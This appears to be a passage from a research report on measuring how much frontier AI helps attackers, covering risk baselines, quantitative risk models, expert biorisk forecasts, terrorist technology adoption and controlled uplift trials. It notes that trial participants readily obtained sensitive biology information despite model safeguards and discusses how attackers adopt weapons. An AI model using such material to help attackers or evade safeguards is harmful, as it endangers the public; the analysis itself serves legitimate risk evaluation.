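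Anterola and colleagues describe a similar gap across the domain. They find large uplift in information, substantial uplift in design, and low, uncertain uplift in carrying out the whole chain of steps. They also say that only Anthropic runs trials of expert uplift and that nobody else can replicate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls this kind of fragmentation, across benchmarks, safety cases and partial quantitative studies, the central obstacle to progress. There is much more evidence than in 2024, but it doesn't yet provide an estimate of uplift for a whole domain.

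### What the attacker would have used instead

The fourth step depends on which baseline you choose, and at least four are reasonable. Suppose 6% of novices complete a difficult task with a new model.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Added by the new model | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 4 points | Has technology since 2021, including AI, made this domain more dangerous? |
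| Today's internet, without AI models | 3% | 3 points | What does someone gain by using AI at all? |
| Best rival model | 5% | 1 point | What would change if the company withheld this model? |
| The company's previous release | 5.5% | 0.5 points | Do the safeguards need to change? |

The company could truthfully report that the model triples success or that it raises success by 9%. One of the first two baselines makes more sense for choosing domains, because the evaluator wants to know what AI as a whole has made possible. A comparison with a rival is more useful for deciding whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, such as releasing the same model only through the company's own servers. They warn against assuming that the restricted release would be safe, since people get around those safeguards too.

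A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large change. If each of ten releases adds 10% to what an attacker can achieve, the total is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the starting level. A company that acted only when a release added more than 20% over the previous one would not act on any of them. If it measured from the starting level instead, it would act at the second release, since 1.1² = 1.21.

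A fixed baseline, the obvious remedy, gets harder to measure over time. A trial in 2026 can't easily give its control group the internet of 2021, before search results came with AI-written answers. Historical records have a similar problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* takes its no-AI baseline mostly from statistics covering the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI, but cautions that cybercrime changes so quickly that data more than a year old may be out of date. Evaluators therefore have to choose between recent figures that include some AI use and older ones that may not reflect current cybercrime.

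Trials with people are also too slow to repeat for every model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests using past trials to train a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Evaluators would then run new trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a preset threshold. If that threshold were set relative to a fixed baseline, the method could catch a series of small gains. But it would work badly in domains where benchmark scores are a poor guide to practical uplift, as they seem to be in biology.

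### When a rival's model becomes the baseline

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and announce its own change. It must also avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

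The limit on overall risk could be much stricter than it looks. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60% of would-be attackers and OpenAI's stop 95%. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently and every attacker tries both models, 43% of attackers get help from at least one model (1 − 0.60 × 0.95). If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped only 61%, still more than the rival's, the figure would rise to 63%. But if everyone who gets past OpenAI's safeguards could also get past the rival's, the figure is 40% both before and after the change. OpenAI would need to know how much the group that gets past its safeguards overlaps with the group that gets past the rival's, and the framework doesn't specify how it would find out.

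The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops two companies with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because the less protective company can't cite the other's safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. Newcomers with weaker safeguards could still lead a decline. If another developer later released a comparable model whose safeguards stopped only 30% of attackers, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards again, provided this did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

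OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary safety review. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to that review, so a rival's release could arguably influence a decision without any public acknowledgement. This seems a larger loophole than the clause that has drawn the criticism.

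Neither provision removes a domain from testing. The net-new test leaves frontier AI out of its baseline, so an outcome doesn't count as already possible just because a rival's model enables it. The moving baseline affects how strongly OpenAI protects a model after testing it.

### Multiplying out the risk

An evaluator can turn these comparisons into an estimate of harm by building a quantitative risk model. The non-profit SaferAI led one of the first systematic attempts, *Toward Quantitative Modeling*. It uses four factors, including the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack.

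The team began by combining types of attacker, target and method, then reduced the combinations to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. They favoured attacks that were historically common and excluded those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Both choices are sensible if modelling time is short, but favouring common attacks makes the scenarios less likely to include net-new harm. Excluding attacks with negligible uplift also means that the average uplift across the nine scenarios would probably overstate the average for cybercrime as a whole.

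For each scenario, they estimated the yearly damage in a world where AI gives attackers no significant help. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, and multiplied the chances of passing each step given success at the previous one. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had models that could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

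Human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of task difficulty, and gave a plausible range for each estimate. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the roles of five different security experts.

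Where both groups estimated the same scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37. In the study, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. A few very high estimates also pulled the human average above the middle half of the human distribution.

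It is hard to tell which group was closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares simulated panels with human ones and notes that suitable studies are scarce, because few studies publish each expert's estimates and a fair test needs one released after the model's training cutoff. Even then, agreement with human experts would show only that the model imitates them well.

AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, but neither benchmark measures persuasion, so the tests were poorly matched to that scenario. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from how the experts expressed uncertainty.

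An invented example shows how that can happen. For quantities, the team fitted a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 200. The mean is about 48. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 30, with a narrower range of 20 to 50, the mean falls to about 32. The mean drops by about a third even though the expert's most likely number is 50% higher than the baseline.

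Brand-new attacks cause a more basic problem, because the baseline is zero. The team's example is unskilled hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The team assumes nobody does this now, so there is no ratio of risk with AI to risk without it. The difference between the two still exists, but somebody has to estimate the absolute number of attackers and attempts without any past record. An evaluator who ranked domains by how many times AI multiplies the risk could therefore rank only amplified harms.

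The model also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't adapt, which probably makes its estimates too high. But it relies on experts to allow for rare catastrophes when they estimate average damage, and they may allow too little, which would make the estimates too low. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, though it thinks the results can help with relative comparisons, such as those used to set priorities.

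*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a simpler model to estimate the risk of biological attacks by lone terrorists. It draws on historical cases, expert judgment and rates from comparable events. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of attack planning also found a significant effect, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If those deaths come from the added half a percentage point, the model assumes that each epidemic would kill about two million people on average, and the result depends on that figure as much as on the probability. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of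 accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

### Asking experts for the odds

In a forecasting study, people estimate the final probability directly, skipping most of the chain. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the experts' medians.

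| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies add protections against jailbreaks and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The 0.3% figure comes from experts' ordinary forecasts for 2028, which already include whatever AI progress each expert expected. The rise to 1.5% therefore shows how much higher experts would put the risk if AI reached a particular level, not the counterfactual uplift from all frontier AI. To estimate that uplift, a study would need to ask experts about a 2028 in which nobody had frontier AI.

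Experts may also have assumed more than they were asked to. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Experts asked to imagine that it had done so by early 2026 might reasonably have inferred that AI was advancing quickly in every other respect, and raised their risk estimates partly for that reason.

OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. If the conditional forecasts were right, the ordinary forecast should then have risen from 0.3% towards 1.5%, but it doesn't seem to have. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median was again 0.3%, even though the survey used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents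 may not have known about o3's result, so this isn't a clean test, but it is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the risk now that the condition is met.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In the later survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, that is the difference between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. An evaluator could rank a domain near the bottom or near the top of a list of priorities depending on which respondents they believed. The definition of "human-caused" also included laboratory accidents, so part of the estimated risk does not come from attackers.

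Parry and colleagues checked some of the forecasts against a trial of novices doing laboratory work. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete the core tasks, and 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closer than virologists, but the groups were small, so the difference may have been due to chance. When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

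The forecasters also estimated how much a stronger result would matter. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, against 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the risk, presumably because most of what prevents an outbreak lies outside the laboratory tasks. This estimate is useful to an evaluator who needs to turn a trial result into a figure for the domain, but it is still a judgment, and predicting the trial correctly would not prove that a forecaster was right about the outbreak risk. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately had a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before they saw the results, not very different from everyone else's.

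Ranking one domain against others requires comparable forecasts for all of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attempts this for 24 risk domains. In its survey, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm would be over five years, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts assessed only domains they knew about, which should make each estimate better informed. But different people therefore assessed different domains, so a domain may rank higher partly because the people who study it are more worried than experts in other domains.

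## How terrorists and criminals have adopted new technologies

Risk models and expert forecasts both depend on a guess about what attackers will do with a newly gained ability. Older technologies offer some evidence. Bombers and thieves quickly adopted some consumer technologies, but terrorists have rarely used some of the weapons that governments feared most.

### Dynamite

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin, who studies terrorism at American University, distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, such as the nuclear one, states control the important tools, which are expensive, hard to develop and secret. In an open revolution, businesses sell the tools to everybody and hobbyists improve them. Cronin considers today's digital technology open, like the inventions of the late nineteenth century.

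Cronin's main precedent is dynamite. Industry wanted it, so production spread worldwide, and anarchists soon used it in bombings that encouraged others to join them. The attacks kept surprising the authorities, whose own experts had not managed to build such weapons. In her book *Power to the People*, she counts 1,291 reported bombings. According to the defence site War on the Rocks, the vast majority happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Bombers seem to have used what was available nearby, although factories and political movements may both have clustered around industrial cities.

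*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, covers how it differs from earlier work. Law, a historian, writes that most earlier scholars studied battlefield weapons that later spread to terrorists. Someone who watched only military technology would have missed dynamite.

### Islamic State's drones

Islamic State first killed with a drone in October 2016, when explosives hidden inside one killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By spring 2017 the group was carrying out from 60 to more than 100 aerial bombings a month in Iraq and Syria.

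*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) explains how the group attacked from the air without an air force. It bought ordinary quadcopters, which are small four-rotor hobby drones, and added a few cheap parts so that they could drop small explosives. A clever high-school student could have made these modifications. Supply and organisation took more work. Purchases of drones and related parts involved at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and two Bangladeshi brothers placed some of the orders through front companies. The group also held cities with factories and stocks of explosives. Its pilots filled in a four-page form for each mission, with checklists for before and after the flight. Forms from 2015 already had a box for "bombing", at least nine months before the group's drones first killed anyone.

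In December 2015 a drone strike killed one of the brothers, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of their associates. The bombing campaign still peaked more than a year later, so the group probably had other suppliers. According to the head of US Special Operations Command, 70 drones were in the air during one 24-hour period in early 2017, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The troops had only small arms to return fire.

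The drones killed few people; military officials estimated more than a dozen. Rassler estimates that dozens more were injured, which is probably too low, since a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was treating at least ten drone victims a day in February 2017. By September, as the group's power collapsed, reported drone sightings had fallen to seven for the month.

Drones let the Islamic State bomb from the air without conventional aircraft. Aerial bombing was an old harm, but it was new for a group of this kind. Drones also amplified the group's older methods, since it used them to scout, film propaganda, correct mortar fire and guide suicide drivers through Mosul.

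### Ransomware and rented crime

Ransomware is older than cryptocurrency, but for a long time gangs had trouble collecting ransoms. A gang that demanded a bank transfer was limited by the shortage of money mules that Herley described. Cryptocurrency lets a victim pay the gang directly, and no bank can reverse the payment. The gang still has to convert the coins into ordinary money, and investigators can sometimes trace the coins on public ledgers, but the gang no longer needs a mule for every payment.

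Cryptocurrency was one of the main reasons ransomware grew, even though it didn't help anyone break into a computer. An evaluator who judged the future of ransomware only by testing hacking tools would have missed it.

The other main reason was the market in criminal services. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, lists ransomware configuration among the services sold to less-skilled users, along with escrow and help with cashing out. In a common arrangement, affiliates rent ransomware from the developers who maintain it, so they don't have to write any software. The affiliates find victims, carry out the attacks and give the developers a share of each ransom.

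Criminologists find the same division of labour across much of cybercrime. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, describe an industrialised economy that depends on shared infrastructure and sells services more than skilled technical work, and where much of the labour is dull. *Crime is boring* draws attention to the support work, done by people with little skill, that lets illegal markets operate on a much larger scale.

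Anyone who judges how inventive criminals are from news reports will overestimate it. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that almost every cybercrime is described as sophisticated, and they attribute this to incentives. A company presumably looks less careless if its attacker was highly skilled.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and it wanted to kill a great many people. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995 and its spending on unconventional weapons in the millions of dollars. The cult seems to have turned to mass attacks after the 1990 parliamentary election. It spent about $7 million on the campaign, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes.

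The cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted several biological attacks from 1990 onwards, but as far as anyone knows they harmed nobody. It also had a chemical programme, which produced the nerve agent sarin. The cult released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

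*オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) traces many of the failures to how the cult was run, drawing on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. A few leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. The hierarchy got both programmes started quickly, but then gave money and authority to people poorly placed to judge technical questions. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The cult also insisted on doing work itself that outsiders could have done more efficiently, partly for secrecy and partly because it expected to save time and money.

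The cult was also easily distracted. Its members searched Nikola Tesla's archive for writings on earthquake machines, and it bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

The police did little about Aum before 1995, but they unintentionally disrupted its weapons work. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building weapons facilities on the land. Aum's leadership took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled the cult's chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

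The cult's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, funding and aim, so they allow a rough comparison of two technologies within one organisation. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons were probably more accessible than biological ones to a group like this. After repeated biological failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

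Danzig and colleagues consider Aum Shinrikyo's failures a warning, because the cult kept going despite accidents and wasted money until something worked. Bleek finds the failures both reassuring and worrying. The cult's biological weapons efforts failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult, so a more competent group might do better.

### The attacks that did not follow

Many people expected imitators after the Tokyo subway attack. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* argued that the attack had weakened a long-standing psychological taboo. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that senior American figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years.

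About 25 years after Aum's attacks, no similar attack had matched their scale. Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria but killed far more people with guns and ordinary explosives.

The more confident the forecasts were, the worse they failed. A 90% chance of an attack within ten years, at a constant yearly rate, implies only a 0.3% chance of 25 years without one (0.1^2.5 ≈ 0.003). If the forecast was even odds, that chance rises to 18%, so 25 years without an attack is only mild evidence against it.

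### Six factors in adoption

| Factor | Islamic State's drones | Ransomware | Aum's biological programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Low, and easy to replace losses | Low for affiliates, who rent | High |
| Reliability | Good enough to hit vehicles and people | High for payment, which banks cannot reverse | No known casualties |
| Ease of use | A few simple changes and some pilot training | Little skill needed by affiliates | Specialist work that the leaders lacked the skills for |
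| Fit with existing methods | Helped suicide drivers and mortar crews | Familiar extortion with a new way to pay | Little connection with the cult's earlier murders |
| Demonstration by others | Limited, since the group was a pioneer | Plenty, since other gangs were visibly getting paid | No successful example to copy |
| Pressure from defenders | Made a cheap substitute for air power attractive | Made payments outside the banks attractive | Led the cult to dismantle its facilities |

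There are too few cases to separate the six factors statistically, but they do rule out some simple explanations. Price alone doesn't explain adoption, because Aum could afford its biological programme and still got nothing from it. Demonstration isn't enough either. Successful dynamite bombings drew imitators, but the Tokyo attack drew very few despite worldwide coverage. Dynamite was on sale and fairly easy to use, whereas copying Aum would have meant repeating years of difficult work. Demonstration probably matters most when the people who see it can already get the tool.

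Reliability and fit seem to matter more. A terrorist group that has one chance at an attack loses a great deal if the weapon fails, so it has reason to prefer a familiar bomb to a more destructive weapon that may not work. A fraud ring can tolerate more failure because it tries thousands of times. That difference alone would make criminals quicker than terrorists to adopt an unreliable AI system.

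Pressure from defenders can slow attackers or push them toward other methods and targets. It delayed Aum by about two years, but it also gave Islamic State a reason to look for weapons that its enemies had not prepared for, and gave thieves a reason to avoid banks. An evaluator who expects a new safeguard to stop attackers should therefore also ask what they would try instead.

Cronin's criteria overlap with these. Avant lists low cost, ease of use, multiple uses, portability and symbolic resonance among them, and objects that almost all of the criteria also describe technologies that do good. The criteria are therefore better for explaining why attackers can adopt a product than for predicting which one they will choose. A pocket calculator, for example, is cheap, portable and easy to use, but terrorists show little interest in it.

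### Old harms first, new harms later

Attackers mostly stick with tools they know. Cronin accepts that most terrorist attacks still rely on weapons such as guns, bombs, vehicles and knives, although she expects open innovation to change that gradually. If this pattern holds for AI, attackers will first use it to do more of what they already do, and harms that nobody could cause before will come later, if at all.

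This gives evaluators a reason to test for amplified harm early, but it also makes early misuse reports a poor guide to new harm. Suppose a new kind of attack never happens in one possible future, and in another it first happens in year five. Reports from the first four years could look the same in both, full of fraud and ordinary hacking. Someone who took those reports as proof that attackers had no interest in anything new would be wrong in the second future and wouldn't find out until year five.

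Rassler (2025) describes terrorist use of drones as relatively stable, interrupted by bursts of rapid innovation. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that the next year will also be quiet. Signs of preparation, such as Islamic State's mission forms, would be more useful, but Iraqi forces found those forms only after the fighting had reached Mosul.

Aum is an exception to the general rule that attackers are conservative in their choice of weapons. It pursued exotic weapons while ordinary ones were available, and Asahara asked which poison was the strongest before he had any. The rule describes the typical attacker, but the few groups that want to kill as many people as possible may be the ones most attracted to a new weapon. Evaluators can rely on the rule more safely for fraud than for biology.

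### One supplier and many attackers

Rented services can spread a harm without making most attackers more skilled. Suppose 1,000 people would use ransomware if they could, but only ten can write it. If all ten work alone, there are ten attackers, but if one of them rents out the software, there could be up to 1,000, even though the other 990 still can't write it.

AI could produce the same growth in two ways. It could teach the 990 to write ransomware, and a trial with novices would detect that. Or it could help one supplier serve many more customers. The same trial would find no uplift in that case, because the novices don't use the model. To catch the second case, evaluators would have to study a capable team and count how many customers it could support with and without the model.

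Evaluators would also have to change the tasks they test. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* notes that discussion centres on new malware and undiscovered software flaws, while suppliers of cybercrime services spend much of their time on administration and maintenance. A model that kept servers running and answered customers' complaints could enlarge the market for these services considerably without solving any hacking problems.

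Suppliers are also convenient targets for safeguards. If a developer detects and bans one account that serves 1,000 criminals, the ban does as much good as banning all 1,000, at least until they find another supplier.

The lesson applies less well to weapons of mass killing. A ransomware developer has many possible customers and earns money from each. Someone selling biological weapons would have very few, and any of them might be an informer. Aum also preferred to do its own work even when help was available. Published instructions spread more easily because their author need not trust or even know the reader. Law mentions Ann Larabee's book *The Wrong Hands*, which describes how openly available manuals spread weapons such as dynamite. In this respect, a public language model may be more like a manual than a criminal supplier.

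### What the record cannot settle

Historians and criminologists mostly study attackers who succeeded or got caught. Avant asks why Cronin's book covers dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle but not, for example, other small arms. Dynamite and the Kalashnikov both spread widely, and a study of weapons that spread cannot show how many similar inventions attackers ignored.

Failed attacks are especially easy to miss. The authorities did not notice Aum's first biological attacks. In 1993 neighbours complained about a smell from one of the cult's buildings and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If the chemical programme had also failed, the biological one might still be unknown. Other groups may have failed without anyone noticing.

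Even the Aum evidence has gaps. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the interviewers could not record them, and the head of the biological programme did not take part. Danzig and colleagues also corrected their first edition, which said the cult's factory methods had produced a small amount of sarin. They now believe the cult made sarin only in the laboratory.

There are also too few attempts at mass killing to estimate how often they succeed. Bleek counts two biological efforts, neither of which killed large numbers of people. But even if half of such attempts succeeded, there would be a one in four chance that both would fail.

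The largest difference between most of these technologies and language models is that the technologies supplied equipment, and the attackers had to find the expertise themselves. A small group can get advice from a language model without recruiting an expert who might go to the police, though the advice wouldn't replace hands-on laboratory experience. A company that hosts the model may notice the questions, but nobody outside the group would see them if the group ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

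AI models that provide expertise on demand could also shorten the time between the first familiar uses of a tool and the first new one. Islamic State spent at least a year preparing its drone bombing campaign, including time spent training pilots and working out procedures. If a model can speed up such preparation, evaluators will have less time to act on early signs than the history of drones suggests.

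## What controlled trials of uplift have found

Evaluators need to know how the same attackers would have done without a new tool, which the history of dynamite, drones and ransomware cannot show. A controlled trial comes closer to showing this. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with or without AI, then compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be keener or better with computers, which could explain why they do better.

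The task stands in for part of an attack, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Ideally, the people who score the results don't know which group produced them, because someone who expects AI to help may score the AI group too generously. The volunteers always know which group they are in, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot.

Biology trials mostly use the internet as their baseline. Anthropic argues that an AI assistant could add a good deal to what the internet provides, because the web is full of contradictory advice and a web page can't help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

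### Biology on paper

The 2024 trials tested planning and found little uplift. RAND, an American research organisation, had people of mixed expertise plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference between the plans. Its participants used public versions of the models, which hindered them by refusing requests. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 used a research version with weaker safeguards, and recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced it. Both trials are now out of date because the models they tested were far weaker than today's.

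By mid-2025 Anthropic had found a larger effect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Claude gave its users notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The institute listed no uplift trial for the other six developers it compared, though it presumably left out older work such as OpenAI's.

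*LLM Novice Uplift* tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that experts had also answered.

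The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The comparison between novices with and without AI is better, but assignment was not fully random, since ten of them alternated between the two. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

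Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar effect. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

### Biology in a laboratory

According to METR (2026), the largest laboratory trial so far was run because nobody knew whether a novice could use a model like OpenAI's o3 to do laboratory work. o3 was already beating most virologists at troubleshooting questions, but good instructions are of limited use to someone who can't carry them out. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had tested ten employees, too few to give a clear answer.

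*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a trial with 153 novices. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could spend four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

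All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before an independent statistician randomly split them into two groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety filters. For the other 76, the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI-written search summaries. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

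Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The only sizeable difference on an individual task was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but with four tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

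After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them. A tenfold gain, as in the earlier hypothetical example of novices making a weapon, looks very unlikely with these models and tasks.

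Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each step of an attack would overstate the total gain. Three steps would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, but the gain estimated with the same statistical model for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. This is probably because the steps aren't independent. A person who is good at one laboratory task tends to be good at the next, with or without AI.

AI seems to have helped people progress more than it helped them finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend, though not a statistically significant one. If novices with AI were getting further, more of them might have finished in six months than in two, but the trial can't confirm that.

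Usage records suggest why the effect was small. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices had little basis for spotting the errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

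The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, since the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Developers' trials with 2026 models

No published laboratory trial seems to have used a model from 2026 or tested experts. Trials of newer models have used only written tasks, and most are reported in the system cards that developers publish with each release.

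Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write full instructions for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Still, nobody wrote a complete procedure, and Anthropic would have called the result notable only if the Mythos group had averaged fewer than 1.8 errors.

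With groups this small, one or two unusual people can shift an average. Opus 4.6 users made more errors than an earlier group of Opus 4.5 users, who averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the earlier group also had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, and may have been better at the task.

Other exercises in the cards have a small control group or none. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, but nobody did the same task without it, so the graders had to judge from the plans how much the model had contributed. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant uplift in a chemistry trial with seven chemists who had the model and three who had only the internet.

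Anthropic also tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge by having biologists plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each biologist worked with someone skilled at using AI. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. When Anthropic ran the exercise in September 2026 with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the others'.

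People without special training did about as well as people with it, but every team had AI. Without scores for similar teams working unaided, we can't tell how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been on this task, so the result is not strong evidence that AI improves the performance of people without training. Expert graders estimated that the first set of plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it. The estimate for work without AI is an informed guess, since no team did the task that way.

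### Hacking exercises

The best evidence on hacking comes from a trial that RAND ran for the AI Security Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 people of different skill levels, half of them with AI, who attempted three complete attacks in a series of exercises between September 2025 and January 2026.

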